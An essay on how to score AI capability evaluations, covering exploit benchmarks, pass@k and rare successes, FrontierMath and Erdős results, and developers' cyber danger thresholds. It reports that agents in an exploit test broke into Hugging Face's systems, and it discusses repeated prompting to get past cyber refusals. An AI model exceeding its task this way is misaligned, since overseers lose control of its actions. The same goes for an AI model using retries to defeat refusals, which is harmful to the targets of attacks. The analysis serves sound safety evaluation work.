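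The two results are compatible, but they measure different things. The label "expert" describes how hard a puzzle is for a person, and every captured flag counts the same, no matter what a similar success would make possible in a real system. Someone who saw only the expert scores would have had no reason to treat Mythos Preview as more dangerous than GPT-5.5.

### Difficulty is not severity

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also sorts tasks by difficulty, but it uses real phones, databases and other systems with no planted flaws. Each challenge sets a goal, such as reading a phone's messages or running code on a server, but doesn't prescribe a method. Since nobody knows in advance whether a usable flaw exists, Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the system's defenses, how closely experts have already examined it and how many steps an attack would probably need.

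FrontierCyber is the suite on which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges to GPT-5.6 Sol's 34. The table breaks those results down by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very accurate for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular expects some individual predictions to be wrong and checks its predictions against the results afterward. The zeros at the Elite level are weak evidence of a limit, because seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%.

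Irregular writes that the highest difficulty a model can reach indicates the real-world impact it could have. Difficulty and impact often go together, since important systems tend to have better defenses, but not always. In the same evaluation, Irregular found that Astra could run commands on a widely used database server if it had network access to the server. Astra also found that a phone app with permission to read text messages could change or delete them. The database flaw would allow far more harm, regardless of which flaw was harder to find.

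Difficulty also changes over time. An attack that once required great skill becomes easy after someone publishes the method, and a patch can make an easy target hard again. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. But the harm from a stranger running commands on a database server doesn't shrink when the attack gets easier, and if anything the risk grows because more people can carry it out.

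FrontierCyber records partial progress separately from solutions. For example, Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name on a test phone. If a model that should have access only to the browser mentions that name, it has probably got information from outside the browser, even if it never reaches its goal.

### Counting the money stolen

The value stolen is a natural measure of a theft's severity. In SCONE-bench, an Anthropic benchmark, models try to steal from simulated copies of smart contracts. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model had eight attempts per contract, and its score was the total value it stole.

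Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. Another model could have exploited 11 of them, a 92% success rate, and still have stolen far less. Much of the gap came from contracts that few or no other models could exploit.

A dollar total is easy to interpret, but it depends heavily on the largest contracts. It also varies with how much money each contract held and the exchange rate on the day of the real theft, which are unrelated to the model. A model can also raise its total by taking more money through a flaw it could already exploit, which is a real increase in harm that a count of successful exploits would not include.

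Money is also a poor measure of most other damage. For example, disabling a hospital's computers might earn an attacker nothing. To score harms like these, someone has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

### How the weights change the ranking

People often agree on which of two outcomes is worse. When Anthropic had security contractors review 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly for 89% of the reports and were within one level for 98%. (If they saw the model's rating first, it may have influenced them.) People have a much harder time agreeing on whether a takeover is twice as bad as a crash or a thousand times as bad. A single severity score requires such numbers, and critics reasonably call them arbitrary.

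Comparing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much the choice of weights can matter. This table sorts the 41 ExploitBench bugs by the highest tier each model reached and gives three possible sets of weights.

| Highest tier reached | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Equal steps | Big step at memory control | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reached the flawed code | 17 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
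| Triggered the bug | 7 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inside the sandbox | 16 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Outside the sandbox | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Control of the program | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 100 |

If each severity level is worth one point more than the level below it, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 84 points to 79. Gemini's score is 17 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 16 × 3 = 79.

The second set of weights reflects the view that the first control of memory is the most important step, because it turns a crash into something an attacker can build on. With these weights, Gemini leads by 127 to 123. The steep weights are for readers who care mainly about attacks that are nearly complete, and with them GPT-5.5 leads by 121 to 16.

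The steep weights come closest to how an attacker would value these results, but they make the score depend on very few events. One bug accounts for 100 of GPT-5.5's 121 points. If the model had stopped one tier lower on that bug, its total would have been 31. Any score that emphasizes rare outcomes has this problem, so evaluators should publish how many events the score depends on and repeat the runs that decide the ranking.

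The choice of weights doesn't always affect which model ranks first. Mythos Preview did at least as well as both of these models at every tier, so it ranks first under any weights that give a worse outcome at least as many points as a milder one. Publishing the count for each tier lets readers check whether one model leads at some tiers and trails at others, which is the only case where they need to debate the weights.

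A simple average doesn't solve the problem, because it implicitly gives every item equal weight. Epoch AI charts ExploitBench results by the average share of the 16 flags that a model earns. Control of the program accounts for two flags, the same as reaching the flawed code, which nearly every model manages. According to AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 flags and GPT-5.5 with Codex averaged 5.51. Mythos Preview's average was about 1.7 times as high, but at the time of the post it had full exploits for 18 bugs, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

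The average can rise even when the number of finished exploits falls. When the software prompted Mythos Preview to keep going, its average rose from 9.55 to 9.90 flags. It got outside the sandbox on more bugs (27 instead of 21) but ran its own code on fewer (16 instead of 18).

The drop from 18 to 16 is probably luck. Cheng and colleagues report 21 different bugs across both sets of runs, so 13 succeeded in both, five only without the urging and three only with it. The difference between five and three is too small to show whether urging helps.

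Scores that combine severity with other qualities are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two internal tests that reward both severe findings and good written reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra security training, scored higher than Sol on one and lower on the other. OpenAI believes it scored lower because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed. The lower score is therefore not good evidence that the model is less dangerous.

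### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI calculated Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench. For each bug, OpenAI combined the flags the model earned across five attempts and calculated their share of the 16 possible flags. If the model ran its own code in any attempt, it earned all 16. OpenAI then averaged these shares over the 41 bugs.

A score of 100% therefore means that Astra ran its own code in at least one of five attempts on every bug. A model that succeeded in only 60% of attempts on each bug would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score.

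Lower scores are much weaker evidence of code execution. GPT-5.6 Sol could have scored its 78.5% with full exploits for as many as 32 bugs or for none, because a model can earn up to 15 of the 16 flags without running its own code.

OpenAI also thinks the scores may be too high because the bugs are old and Astra may have learned about them in training. On one bug from 2023, Astra failed to build an exploit from the description and the fix. It then recalled a different known flaw from 2024 that was also in the old version of V8, and used it to run its own code.

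Mythos Preview took a different approach to the same 2023 bug. Cheng and colleagues report that it built an almost perfectly reliable exploit using a plan that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. The grader gives both results full marks, but Mythos Preview's is much better evidence of skill with an unfamiliar bug.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a stronger model couldn't score higher. Every severity scale eventually reaches this limit. Evaluators can then add more severe outcomes to the top of the scale, which keeps new scores comparable with older ones. They can also replace the targets with newer ones, but that breaks the comparison.

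OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that concern about the old bugs led the company to replace them with 20 severe V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. The new test counts only code execution, and Astra scored 39.0%.

Astra's memory of the older bugs is not the only likely reason for the drop from 100% to 39.0%. The scoring also seems to have changed. With 20 bugs, a best-of-five score would have to be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% must be an average over repeated attempts. Some of the new bugs may also not allow code execution under the test conditions.

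In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score of 5.5% on the same test to the 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. This correction reduces Astra's advantage from about sevenfold to 3.4-fold, which is still a large jump between models released two months apart.

The most severe outcomes are above the top level of ExploitBench's ladder. Controlling V8 is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab, which is still inside the browser's sandbox. In a separate test supervised by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. The first success took 29 hours, on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

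This is one success against one browser, so it gives almost no information about how often Astra would succeed against others. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. But a single confirmed success shows that Astra can reach this tier.

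## Rare successes in mathematics

The frequency of rare successes is easier to measure in mathematics than in security, because failed attempts do no harm and a computer can check many of the answers.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) note that the small model Llama 3.1 8B can match a related model almost nine times its size on two sets of mathematics problems when given repeated attempts and a perfect checker. For proofs, the closest thing to a perfect checker is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

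### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by mathematicians. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very unlikely. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems from the benchmark's base set, Tiers 1–3, and 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

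| Runs | Solved at least once, GPT-5 | Solved at least once, ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | 80 (27%) |
| 2 | 101 (35%) | 99 (34%) |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 117 (40%) |
| 8 | 123 (43%) | 130 (45%) |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 142 (49%) |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | not run |

With repeated runs, GPT-5 could solve over 50% more problems than in a single run. But the gains shrank quickly. The first doubling of runs reduced the number of unsolved problems by 8%, and the last by less than 3%. Under a power law, each doubling would have reduced that number by the same percentage.

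We can also estimate how many problems GPT-5 solved exactly once. If we pick 16 of the 32 runs at random, a problem with a single success has an even chance of being unsolved in that sample. Halving the runs loses only about four problems on average, so at most eight or nine of the 134 had a single success. GPT-5 solved most of the others several times, and a modest number of runs would have been enough to solve them.

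To look for rarer successes, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. For any one of these problems, 132 failures in total are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.2%. In Epoch AI's example, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

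Epoch AI combined GPT-5's 32 runs with every other run it had on file, from several developers' models, and found that 165 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI guessed that all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited runs.

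Errors in the test probably caused part of that ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, whereas the 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10%. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong every time, so more attempts don't help.

*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* (Naskręcki) describes eleven independent attempts at a calculation with seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt got the right answer, although the attempts collectively covered most of the solution. This suggests why successes can be rare even when a model has most of the knowledge it needs. As in long agent tasks, a modest gain per step would make a large difference. If all seven steps were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 71% to 90% would produce about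 five correct answers in eleven attempts instead of one. However, one success in eleven is weak evidence and is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 41%.

### Tier 4

Tier 4 is a smaller set of much harder FrontierMath problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 of them. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, so it solved eight different problems in total.

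The next big rise came with GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%) in one run, when the previous record was 19%. Before that run, all models together had solved 13. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the problems, which could have given its model an unfair advantage, but the model solved only five of those 28 and ten of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

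By September 12, 2026, AI models had together solved every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem at least once, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had just solved the last one. This total combines many models and runs, so it doesn't mean that Astra or any other model would score 100% in a single run.

### Does training add ability or only reliability?

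Developers improve models' mathematical ability partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no success to learn from. Kazdan and colleagues point out that training on hard problems therefore requires enough attempts to include some successes. At a 1% success rate, for example, 64 attempts have only a 47% chance of producing at least one success.

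Reinforcement learning might therefore do little more than turn rare successes into frequent ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave the same problems to base models and to versions of those models trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

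Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. Training has raised pass@1 from 5% to 30%, but the trained model can never solve more than 50 problems. The base model solves more than 50 on average with 14 attempts at each problem, and about 99 with 100 attempts.

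In reply, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a base model given many attempts sometimes reaches the right number through wrong reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead at large k. This objection applies less to FrontierMath, where answers are hard to guess, and hardly at all to proofs in Lean.

Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. Even so, a finite number of failures can't prove that the base model's chance of solving them was exactly zero.

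These views imply different things about a rise in pass@1. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, evaluators could have predicted the rise from the older model's pass@k, and an attacker with a large budget could already have obtained the same results at a higher price. But if training adds ability, the new model may succeed at tasks where a thousand attempts by the old one would have failed, and evaluators could not have predicted this from the old model's pass@k.

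Epoch AI suggested counting how many of the problems a new model solves had already been solved by some earlier model. For GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, that was 11 out of 15. The other four were new, so the result seems to reflect both better reliability and new abilities, with reliability accounting for more of it. In the office-work experiment by Milletarì and Kundu, by contrast, extra training raised pass@1 and left pass@20 almost unchanged.

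The Tier 4 count can't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because successive models also differ in size, data and tools. But evaluators can use it to check whether the earlier models' rare successes would have predicted the later ones. In this case, they would have predicted most of them and missed about a quarter.

### Success rates on open Erdős problems

Published success rates also exist for problems that no human had solved. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, ranging from forgotten puzzles to central questions in their fields, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. In August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems then open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of five models on these conjectures. Each model had one attempt per conjecture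 to prove or disprove it in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. On these scores alone, luck could explain the difference. If Astra and Sol were equally good and had two successes between them, Astra would have both about a quarter of the time.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to its setup.

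| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time and most of the others never, so its benchmark score of 3% is not its chance of success on each problem. Its successes on those two were rare only in the sense that few problems on the list are like them. Problems 548 and 571 are closer to the rare successes that a single run misses. Astra failed each of the 56 unsolved problems two to five times, which is too few attempts to rule out a substantial success rate on any particular one. For example, three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

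Problem 1 shows how a budget can exclude the most interesting result. It dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

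It did this during the benchmark run, but the success cost $405, over the $300 limit, so it didn't count toward the score. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software used Sol's lower prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, and so it accidentally allowed about $550 per attempt. They later corrected the score by removing every success that had cost more than $300.

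They estimate the cost per success at roughly $10,000, which they consider modest for an important open problem. Going further was more expensive, with all the attempts together costing over $220,000 and solving five problems, or about $44,000 per problem.

These rates may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and then fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, was 18 pages long in ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the ordinary-language version could cite.

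Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier experiment in which a formal proof-search system tried 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, or 2.5%, close to Astra's 3%. But the 353 were the statements volunteers had already written in Lean, including weaker variants and parts of larger problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the system had unambiguously solved. Two systems can have nearly equal success rates but very different achievements if one set of problems is much harder.

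Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by AI or by people, as of October 29. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), each group either solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent.

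Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. This figure is rough because it mixes full solutions with partial progress and assumes that each group corresponds to one problem. The model may also have had several attempts at the problems it failed to solve, in which case the 9% is closer to a pass@k than to an ordinary success rate.

The average score over the 4,000 problems would have looked poor, at 9.3%. But the results included an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that has a million-dollar prize. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Because this result counts as only one problem in 4,000, the average without it would have been 9.275%.

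OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4%, but it includes only errors found in one day, so it can't be used to estimate the total. Many of the proofs also have Lean versions, which a computer can check, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For these, the main remaining risk is that the Lean statement differs from the intended problem. Human readers have to find any mistakes in the other proofs.

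OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, not counting failures. If each failed problem used as much computing as each success, the total would be about 32 hours per result. It would be higher if failures ran longer, as they usually did in Irregular's cyber tests.

### Proofs last longer than exploits

Single results mattered more than the average because a correct proof settles its problem for good. A 1% chance per attempt of solving an important problem is nearly as useful as certainty, as long as someone can run a few hundred attempts and use Lean to find the one that worked. The natural measure is the number of problems solved at least once, which can only grow.

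An exploit can also be reused, but only on machines that still have the flaw, and it loses most of its value once their owners install the patch. Attackers have to keep finding new exploits, so they care about how often a model produces them as well as whether it has ever produced one.

This makes a list of past successes a better summary of a model's achievements in mathematics than of its danger in security. For the same reason, evidence about security goes out of date faster. A proof from 2026 will still be correct in 2036, but by then a 2026 success rate against Firefox will be poor evidence about the browser people are using.

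A failed attempt to prove an open conjecture also doesn't make later attempts harder, so the number of attempts, k, can be as large as the budget allows. In an attack on a live network, defenders may notice a failed attempt and strengthen the network, so the relevant k may be one or two.

### Successes without a denominator

Most famous AI results in mathematics come without a count of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and call such results a numerator without a denominator. A company that announces ten solutions might have tried 12 problems or 12,000.

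In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. If it had spent nine times as much on those failures, the cost per success would have been ten times what readers were likely to infer.

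Selection can also happen among attempts at the same problem. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research whose solutions they haven't published. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions*, about the project's first ten problems in February 2026, that some of its proofs were the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. If an expert always picked the best of three attempts, a model with a 30% success rate would appear to have a 66% rate. OpenAI believed that at least five of its answers to the ten problems were probably correct. It had at first thought the same of a sixth, but later concluded that it was wrong.

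For the third set, in October, the organizers ran every system themselves and thirty experts graded the anonymized answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system that an academic team built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions cost over $900 each, compared with about $5 each for the first seven. Readers can work this out only because the organizers fixed the list of problems in advance and published the failures and the total costs.

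Selective reporting distorts success rates and costs, but it can't make a checked proof wrong. One success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, however many failures the company left out. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and said that Claude Fable 5 had been used to find it. Six weeks later, Epoch AI reported that the same model scored 0% on the 68 Erdős conjectures. Nobody can calculate a success rate from Alpöge's result without knowing how many attempts he made and how much he guided the model. But anyone who saw only the benchmark score would have underestimated what the model could help a mathematician do.

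## Which measures danger thresholds should rest on

A developer has to use results like these to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Large developers publish frameworks that set the thresholds for this decision, and the wording of those frameworks determines how much a rare success counts.

### How the frameworks word their cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

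1. With suitable tools, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits of every severity level, without human help.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

Neither definition specifies a number of attempts, a budget or a success rate. The word "can" covers a model that succeeds every time and one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and "many" could mean five systems or fifty. OpenAI later explained High as the ability to develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. On that reading, a model that can exploit one hardened system is already High, and the difference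 between High and Critical depends heavily on the word "many".

The same framework does use numbers elsewhere. One way to reach its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

OpenAI leaves the details of its cybersecurity danger thresholds to its tests. For automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a danger threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers these scores along with expert testing and other evidence, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. Testers are supposed to approximate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model, so they use its strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. These instructions don't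 cover how many times testers should try.

OpenAI published numerical thresholds for biology when it released GPT-6 Astra. It used four sets of questions to test for High ability and took each threshold from the performance of human experts. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Questions about | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
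|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High.

All four scores are averages, so they could hide a rare success. This happened in a separate test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The test measures how well a model can get around biosecurity screening. Versions of the two models without the usual refusals had almost the same average, 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.728 for Astra, but one of Astra's responses was the first from any model to get full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts had doubts about how efficient and reliable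 the method was, so it may not work in practice.

Other frameworks were no more specific in their 2025 versions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to assess the risk of large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, but they can define their own risk levels. Under the code, testers should also match the skill and effort of realistic attackers, which implies a testing budget, but the code doesn't specify one. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document that relates its practices to the EU code and California's law and keeps the Preparedness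 Framework as their foundation.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that after a few days of testing, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It concluded only on September 1, after more testing, that Astra met the Critical threshold.

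OpenAI presents its evidence together and doesn't name a decisive result. But several of its benchmarks give the model a known vulnerability, while the first condition for the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. The most direct evidence comes from tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised on real, hardened software. OpenAI says that up to 64 copies of the model worked together with web access, and that the experts could check results and stop anything unsafe but couldn't offer ideas or steer the research.

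Astra broke out of a hardened browser in the attack described earlier. It also attacked the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and used one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary account.

A new internal test, Sandbox Bench, supports the same conclusion. It has 22 targets modeled on software that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. If the models were equally good, a split this favorable to Astra would occur about once in 500 comparisons.

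OpenAI had rated Sol only High because Sol could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. The two ratings therefore differed mainly in whether a complete attack had happened at all. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the browser and kernel tests included, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate from them.

These results don't fully match the wording of the first condition, because they involve one browser and one operating system rather than "many" hardened systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's test of long attack scenarios is closer to the second condition. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol, and that the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

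OpenAI probably inferred from a few successes that more effort would produce others. This was reasonable, since the company treats every test as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it was a judgment, and another company with the same results could have waited for a success against a third or fourth hardened target.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its November models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) usefully lists the tests that informed this assessment separately from those included as additional information, so readers can see which results were supposed to matter. Results published two weeks after the system card show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the UK institute's hardest cyber range, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as a test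 of novel attacks on a hardened company network. These successes are good evidence for the second condition.

### The argument for a threshold based on one success

With Astra, OpenAI gave great weight to a few complete attacks. There is an argument that developers should write this into their thresholds:

1. Some severe harms need only one success.
2. The people who might cause those harms can afford many attempts.
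3. They can recognize the attempt that worked.
4. Therefore, a threshold for those harms should depend on the chance of at least one severe success within a stated budget.

Critics of the first premise can point out that an attacker with a working exploit still has to deliver it, avoid detection and do damage before it causes a catastrophe. In biology, OpenAI similarly worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one of its safeguards, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

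The whole attack should count as one attempt. OpenAI's catastrophic cyber scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A self-spreading exploit needs very little further work after the first success. For the other two scenarios, success should mean completing the whole operation, so that p, the per-attempt success rate, includes the chance of each later step succeeding.

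But the first premise is false for harms that depend on volume. If a model helps thousands of criminals commit ordinary fraud, the damage is roughly proportional to the number of successes, so an average success rate or a cost per success measures it well. The argument therefore supports a one-success measure much more strongly for OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, which is mainly about unprecedented attacks, than for its High threshold, which is mainly about volume.

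The second premise seems to ignore safeguards. Someone who asks a commercial model to attack the same target a thousand times may lose access long before finishing. OpenAI says it may restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts to chain exploits.

However, the rating decides which safeguards a model needs, so assuming those safeguards when making the rating would be circular. Someone who stole the model could make as many attempts as they could pay for. Some harms involve no malicious user. For example, OpenAI describes an incident in which agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

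Refusals alone don't keep the number of attempts small either. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around cyber refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. If each of Astra's refusals were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past at least one. (This leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, such as the separate systems that monitor conversations.)

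Safeguards matter when deciding whether to release a model. If monitoring reliably stops an attacker after five attempts, the risk from ordinary users depends on pass@5. Evaluators should therefore report two attempt limits, one for someone who has the model without safeguards and one for a user of the released product.

The third premise fails whenever an attacker can't test an attempt before relying on it. SecureBio's experts could not tell whether Astra's best response would work in practice, and a novice would be even less able to tell. An exploit that works on the attacker's own copy of a program may still fail on the real target if the target is configured differently.

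This objection changes the budget but not the measure. An attacker who can't recognize a success, or who gets only one chance to act, effectively has k = 1, which the one-success threshold already covers. That threshold differs from an ordinary success rate only when retrying helps, which depends on the conditions described earlier.

### What each measure detects

No single measure covers everything a threshold needs.

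| Measure | Detects | Misses | Cost to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Broad improvement | A jump on a few hard tasks | Low for a rough figure; dozens of runs for small changes |
| Pass@k | Successes that retrying would produce | Severity, unless the test counts only severe successes | At least k attempts per task |
| Pass^k | Whether a model or safeguard works every time | Rare successes | At least k attempts per task |
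| Cost per success | Attacks becoming affordable | Unsolved tasks; failures that alert the target | Enough attempts to see several successes |
| Top-tier count | The first severe successes, however rare | How much effort they took, unless reported | Many attempts, plus a check of each success |
| Time horizon | Growth in the length of tasks a model can do | Severity; rare successes on much longer tasks | High, because experts must do the long tasks too |

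Most of these measures are available for the step from Sol to Astra, and they differ widely in how large they make it look. The mean score on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests finding vulnerabilities in browser software, rose by about six points. OpenAI reports that Irregular estimated Astra's cost per success at about a third of Sol's, at equal prices per token. On Sandbox Bench, the number of successes on mostly unknown flaws rose tenfold.

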